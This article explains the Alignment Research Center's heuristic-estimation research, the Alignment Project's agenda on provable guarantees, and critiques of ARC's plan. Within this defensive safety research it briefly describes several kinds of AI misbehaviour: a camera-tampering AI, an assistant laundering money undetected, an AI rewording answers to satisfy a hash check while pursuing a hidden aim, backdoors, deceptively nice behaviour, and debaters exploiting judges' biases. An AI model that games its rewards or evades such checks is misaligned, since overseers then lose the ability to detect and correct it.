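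Some parts of the sum are quick to compute. For example, one can split 100 variables into 25 groups of four and allow pairs only within a group. This leaves 3²⁵ terms, about 850 billion, but their sum factors into a product of 25 short sums like the one above. Each such partial sum is a natural estimate of the whole, and the problem is how to merge two such estimates.

The authors used a distribution in which each covariance is an independent standard normal draw. Different terms are then uncorrelated, so the regression weights depend only on how many terms each partial sum has and how many they share. For two partial sums of 100 terms each, regression adds them if they share no terms, but gives each a weight of 2/3 if they share 50, to limit the double counting.

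Counting the shared terms is #P-hard, by a reduction from counting the solutions of a 3SAT formula, which has three parts in each clause. The reduction assigns four separate normal variables to each occurrence of a variable in the formula, and pairs these four in one way for "true" and another for "false". In the first partial sum, all occurrences of a variable must have the same value, but clauses may be false. In the second, each clause must take one of the seven combinations of values, out of eight, that make it true, but different occurrences of a variable may disagree. A term that appears in both sums represents a consistent assignment that makes every clause true, so the number of shared terms is the number of solutions.

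Lincoln's other papers rely heavily on reductions, so this proof resembles her work, but the paper does not credit any part to a particular author.

The theorem rules out a fast method for exact linear merges, unless every problem in #P has a polynomial-time algorithm. It leaves open whether a merge that isn't a weighted sum could be fast and accurate. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no fast and accurate merge of any kind exists, but they have not proved it.

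It is also a worst-case result. It shows that some pairs of partial sums are hard to merge, but leaves open whether typical pairs are. That is still a problem for a general-purpose estimator, which has to handle any argument it receives. The authors separately worry about arguments chosen to mislead the estimator, such as one that computes all the positive terms of a sum and none of the negative ones.

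An approximate merge is easier. The paper's algorithm draws random terms from one partial sum, checks what fraction also belong to the other, and uses these estimated overlaps in the regression. The result is approximately accurate with high probability, but the method can become extremely slow when the estimates nearly coincide. If two partial sums have a billion terms each and differ in only one term, the bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of about 10³⁶.

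With only two estimates, dropping one is an easy fix, because the other is then approximately accurate for both. With many estimates this may not work, because one of them can nearly equal a combination of several others without being close to any single one. A modified form of regression would probably remove the slowdown, but the authors believe it could make the merged estimate no longer self-accurate. They do not know of a method that avoids both problems.

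### The permanent of a matrix

In the second case study, the regression weights are easy to compute, but the merged estimate behaves badly. The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is a sum of products, one for each way to choose n entries with exactly one in each row and each column. It is the determinant without the minus signs. Unlike the determinant, which is easy to compute, the permanent is #P-hard even for matrices of 0s and 1s.

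The presumption of independence gives three quick estimates, depending on which restrictions one ignores:

- The row estimate multiplies the row sums together and scales the result by n!/nⁿ. It ignores the rule that the entries must come from different columns.
- The column estimate does the same with the column sums, so it ignores the rule about rows.
- The matrix-sum estimate ignores both rules. It raises the sum of all entries to the power n and multiplies by n!/n²ⁿ.

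The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has permanent 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. Its row sums are 2 and 1, so the row estimate is 2/4 × 2 = 1. Its column sums are 1 and 2, so the column estimate is also 1. Its entries add up to 3, so the matrix-sum estimate is 2/16 × 9 = 1.125.

The authors merged the three estimates by regression over matrices whose entries are independent standard normal draws. For 3-by-3 matrices, the merged estimate is about 0.87 times the sum of the row and column estimates, minus 0.30 times the matrix-sum estimate. Because of the subtraction, the merged estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries, and the permanent of such a matrix is never negative. For example, if a 3-by-3 matrix has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, its row and column estimates are both 0, but its matrix-sum estimate is 6/729, or about 0.008. The merged estimate is therefore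 about −0.0025, while the true permanent is 0.

The error is tiny, and the Alignment Research Center does not expect every first estimate to be reasonable. But it does expect G to be able to correct a mistake when given an argument that reveals it. Here the argument would be a short proof that the permanent cannot be negative, and the authors found no natural way for G to take it into account and stay accurate. G could return a fixed constant for every matrix without negative entries, and with the right constants this might even be accurate, but it would discard all three estimates in exactly the cases where they are needed.

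A more sensible merge for such matrices is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the matrix-sum estimate. This is equivalent to correcting the matrix-sum estimate first for the rule about rows and then for the rule about columns. The result is never negative when the entries are nonnegative, and it is correctly 0 for the matrix with a single 1. For the 2-by-2 matrix above, it is 0.89, closer to the true value of 1 than the regression merge's 1.375.

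But this merge is not accurate. For matrices of 0s and 1s, its errors do not average to zero and are correlated with the estimate itself. For matrices with normally distributed entries, it is not well defined, because the matrix-sum estimate can be zero when the other two are not. Accuracy is about what one can add to an estimate to improve it, so it suits weighted sums much better than products and ratios.

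A defender of accuracy could object that the choice of distribution made this test unfair. Only about one in 512 random 3-by-3 matrices with normal entries has no negative entry, so such matrices had little effect on the regression. But the defender would then have to say which distribution is right, and the authors regard this as perhaps the greatest weakness of the whole approach. G is supposed to give a best guess from the arguments it has, and those arguments do not specify a distribution over other possible problems.

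Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for iterated estimation and error orthogonality. They still think a good estimator should satisfy some formal version of the principle of unpredictable errors, but they don't have a version they are happy with. By the time the paper appeared, ARC had shifted most of its effort to modelling the statistics of a neural network's internal activations.

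### Three proposed uses for neural networks

The authors want an estimator mainly to predict how neural networks will behave. They describe three possible uses, all of which require a working estimator G and a way to find good arguments about a network. They suggest that a computer might learn those arguments while the network is training.

Mechanistic anomaly detection would flag cases where a network does well for an unusual reason. For example, a financial assistant might score well in training because it invests wisely, and later score well because it launders money in a way the scoring doesn't detect. Given only the arguments that explain the good training scores, G would predict a poor score in the second case, and the gap between the predicted and actual scores would indicate an anomaly.

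In safe distillation, developers have a slow network they trust and a fast one they don't, and the two behave alike on the training data. Given arguments that explain why they agree, the heuristic estimator G would use the fast network's internal computations on a new input to estimate the slow one's output. If the reason for the agreement no longer applied, the estimate could differ from the fast network's output.

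Low probability estimation concerns disasters too rare to find by testing. A failure that happens once in a billion inputs takes about a billion random tests to find, but G might estimate its probability from the network's structure. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried a simple version on small language models. They fitted a probability distribution to each model's output scores and extrapolated to the rare cases. This worked better than random sampling but not as well as importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output.

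## Provable guarantees and heuristic arguments in AI safety

Lincoln appears to have published only four sentences about her views on AI safety, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. She writes that the alignment problem is fundamental and that human flourishing depends on solving it. She thinks approaches that seek provable guarantees suit situations where a solution must be "robust to optimization pressure", and she supports the AI Security Institute's efforts to find alignment protocols with such guarantees. Under research interests, she says only that she is interested in approaches that would lead to such guarantees.

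The AI Security Institute also publishes her statement on the website of the Alignment Project, which she advises, so the endorsement comes from inside the project. Another adviser, Shafi Goldwasser, praises the same approaches there in nearly the same words, which suggests a shared draft. But Goldwasser cites AI's appeal as a target for attackers, while Lincoln cites optimization pressure, so that phrase probably best reflects her own thinking.

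### Optimization pressure

Lincoln does not define the term, but in AI safety it usually means that a search for high scores will also find the flaws in the scoring. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly accepts one bad answer in a million. An AI that submits a bad answer at random will almost certainly fail. But if it can first try a billion bad answers on the same grader, it will find about a thousand that pass, so the low error rate no longer offers protection.

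Training can have this effect without any intent to cheat. In an example ARC has long used, an AI guards a diamond and earns a reward whenever the security camera shows the diamond in place. Training strengthens any behaviour that produces the right picture, including tampering with the camera.

Tests on random inputs measure average behaviour, while an optimizer searches for the worst case. This difference is close to the one between average-case and worst-case hardness. A proof that covers every input is attractive here because it holds no matter how someone found the input.

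### What the Alignment Project wants to prove

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory*, the part of the Project's research agenda closest to Lincoln's field, gives a better idea of what such guarantees might look like. Much of it concerns how people, or weaker AIs, can supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. One proposal is debate, in which two AIs argue and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

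In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one AI breaks a hard claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Its designers proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. The theorem holds only if the argument does not hinge on one fragile step and the estimator has more computing power than the prover. The proof that a suitable estimator exists also relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The institute wants researchers to weaken these conditions or show that they are necessary, and considers every existing debate protocol insufficient in some way.

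The agenda also covers when it is possible to defend against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave on particular inputs. Another problem is that when a task has many acceptable answers, an AI can pick the one that serves a hidden aim. Developers could restrict its choice by accepting only answers with a certain hash, a short code computed from the text, but the AI could keep rewording its preferred answer until the hash matched.

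According to the AI Security Institute, the Project funded more than 60 projects in its first round. Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### Lincoln's argument

Spelled out, her argument seems to need four premises, the last of which she leaves implicit:

- People need a solution to the alignment problem.
- The solution will come under optimization pressure.
- Provable guarantees hold up under that pressure better than other evidence does.
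- Research like the Alignment Project's can deliver such guarantees.

Someone could agree that alignment must be solved but doubt that solving it requires proofs. In August 2026 Christiano estimated a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He also thinks people could fail to apply workable methods properly. If his estimate is right, fundamentally new methods are an important backup plan.

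The claim about optimization pressure is the strongest. The physicist Mike Winer points out in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that training has heavily optimized a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nature's parameters have not been optimized this way. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate how often users ask for homework help, but a risky way to judge a model's honesty.

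How much protection a proof gives is less clear, because optimization can exploit anything the proof's assumptions leave out. Debate depends on human judges, whose biases the UK AI Security Institute describes as highly correlated, so adding more judges may not cancel them out. A debater trained to win could learn to exploit those biases. A valid proof can also rest on a false assumption, as happened with the hardness assumption behind Lincoln's key-exchange scheme. Still, people can at least see from a proof which assumptions to worry about, which they can't see from a passed test.

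The main reason to doubt that such guarantees are achievable comes from a 2024 paper in which Lincoln, Christiano and colleagues wrote that strong proofs about large neural networks seem out of reach and proposed heuristic arguments instead.

### Proofs about models and proofs about protocols

Lincoln has not publicly explained how her statement fits with the paper. What follows is an analysis, not her view.

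The two positions can be consistent because they may concern different kinds of proof. The pessimism in the 2024 paper is about proofs about a model, such as a proof that a particular network never gives instructions for making a weapon, whatever the input. Such a proof would have to deal with billions of parameters that nobody designed.

A proof about a training or oversight protocol doesn't have to depend on how the network works internally. It might show that honesty is the best strategy for any debater with limited computing power. Cryptographers similarly prove that a scheme is secure against every sufficiently slow eavesdropper, whatever method the eavesdropper uses. Lincoln's statement specifically mentions protocols.

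A heuristic estimate might put the chance of a catastrophic output at one in a trillion without proving that the figure is right. The UK AI Security Institute includes heuristic arguments in the same research agenda because it expects many arguments about AI systems to fall short of full proof. The Alignment Project has also funded ARC's work on heuristic arguments, so one can support the Project without believing that proofs about large models are feasible.

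The approaches could complement each other. The debate theorem describes play in equilibrium but does not show whether training has brought two particular models to an equilibrium. An estimate might help answer that question. Researchers can also prove theorems about an estimator's average accuracy.

ARC, however, hopes to train models to lower their estimated chance of catastrophe, which would put the estimator under optimization pressure. If the estimator failed to detect some catastrophic behavior, training could push the model toward that behavior. A heuristic method therefore needs the strongest justification in the circumstances Lincoln emphasises.

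### Matching random sampling

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around the more concrete goal of outperforming random sampling at predicting what neural networks do. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Estimating that by checking whole outputs for the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately would take only about three million.

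Everything depends on the independence. If two of the conditions always occur together, the true risk is one in 10¹², a million times higher.

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that a "mechanistic" estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. Under this conjecture, every network has an explanation, no longer than roughly the size of the network, that lets the estimator match the accuracy of N random runs in about the time those runs would take. ARC requires the estimator to handle randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could simply state the answer.

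ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a heuristic argument gives its average output as 0. If 100 random inputs all give 1, a sampler will estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator will give about 0.0001, because it counts the 100 known results and keeps its estimate of 0 for the rest. ARC's view is that if the network really does always output 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should keep its low estimate until it has that explanation, even though this looks obtuse.

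### Results on random networks and products

The main result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons with random weights. These simple networks alternate between taking weighted sums and applying a fixed function to each result. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied how to estimate a given network's average output over normally distributed inputs.

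A single neuron's average output can be calculated without running the network. If the input follows a standard bell curve and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, calculus gives an average of about 0.399. Estimating this by sampling would take about 3,400 runs to get within about 0.01. The new method does similar calculations layer by layer, tracking averages, correlations between pairs of neurons and, for greater precision, correlations among larger groups.

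For networks of fixed depth with n neurons per layer, the authors proved that their best method is n times faster than sampling, on average over random weights, when the target error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the method also worked in tests with the more common function that zeroes out negative values. With 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

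The method did especially well on rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random runs, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling with that budget has only about a 1% chance of seeing such an event even once. However, these comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method often runs slower than sampling because its code is not optimized for real hardware.

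Christiano and Hilton are among the authors, who thank Neyman for work that helped inspire the project but do not mention Lincoln. The Alignment Project funded the research, but nothing indicates that Lincoln had any part in the grant.

ARC has also made progress on three problems much closer to the 2024 paper. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers the chance that a random point satisfies many random linear constraints, the number of solutions to a random 3SAT formula, and the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. The method multiplies in one factor at a time and simplifies the result after each step, keeping the information most likely to matter for the remaining factors. It roughly matches or beats sampling on the first two problems but is further behind on permanents. These are average-case results, so they do not conflict with the #P-hardness of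 exact counting in the worst case.

Hilton has since announced a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's odds

None of these methods yet works in general for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. In a random network, large groups of neurons have little organised effect, so an estimator can mostly ignore them. Training can make a few of these effects very important. ARC therefore wants to build an explanation during training, as the structure forms. In his overview for ARC, Winer admits that it does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He also says he cannot begin to explain how mechanistic anomaly detection, one of the uses proposed in 2024, would work.

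David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, left because he doubted the plan could succeed. ARC supported him in writing up his criticisms and introduced them on its blog.

Matolcsi questions ARC's belief that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation. His most troublesome example is the Hadamard conjecture. It holds that for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected this to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. Christiano thinks ARC's belief is very likely right, because people have eventually explained almost every surprising computation they have studied.

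Matolcsi worries more about facts that a model learns from data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the outside world, and no analysis of its weights can explain those events. But if ARC accepts this pattern without explanation, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" in the same way, since the nice behavior could be deceptive. Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain all of a model's computation and take only facts about the data as given, preferring the simplest ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas the claim that a model always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the model.

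Another objection is that a search for the best explanation could waste effort on theories the model doesn't know. For example, a model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing about gravity. The search could spend its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the parts of the model that matter for safety. Christiano replied that ARC no longer has to choose which behaviours to explain, because the explanation should describe the structure training has put into the model, and the estimator works out the remaining details as it runs. He conceded that ARC must still decide which facts about the data to include.

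These answers are clearer than what ARC had in 2025, but they also make the task larger, as Christiano admits. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond. The results on random networks can't settle the dispute, because those networks contain no learned facts or structure to explain.

Matolcsi puts the full plan's chance of working at about 0%, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. When Christiano returned to lead ARC in August 2026, he gave it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to use those explanations to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling.

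Both men expect the plan to fail, but they disagree about whether the remaining chance justifies the effort. Christiano thinks it does, because success would greatly reduce the risk of AI taking over. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower that risk from, say, 20% to 19.6%. His main doubt is whether finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is about as easy as training the network, which he considers less likely than not. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know by August 2027.
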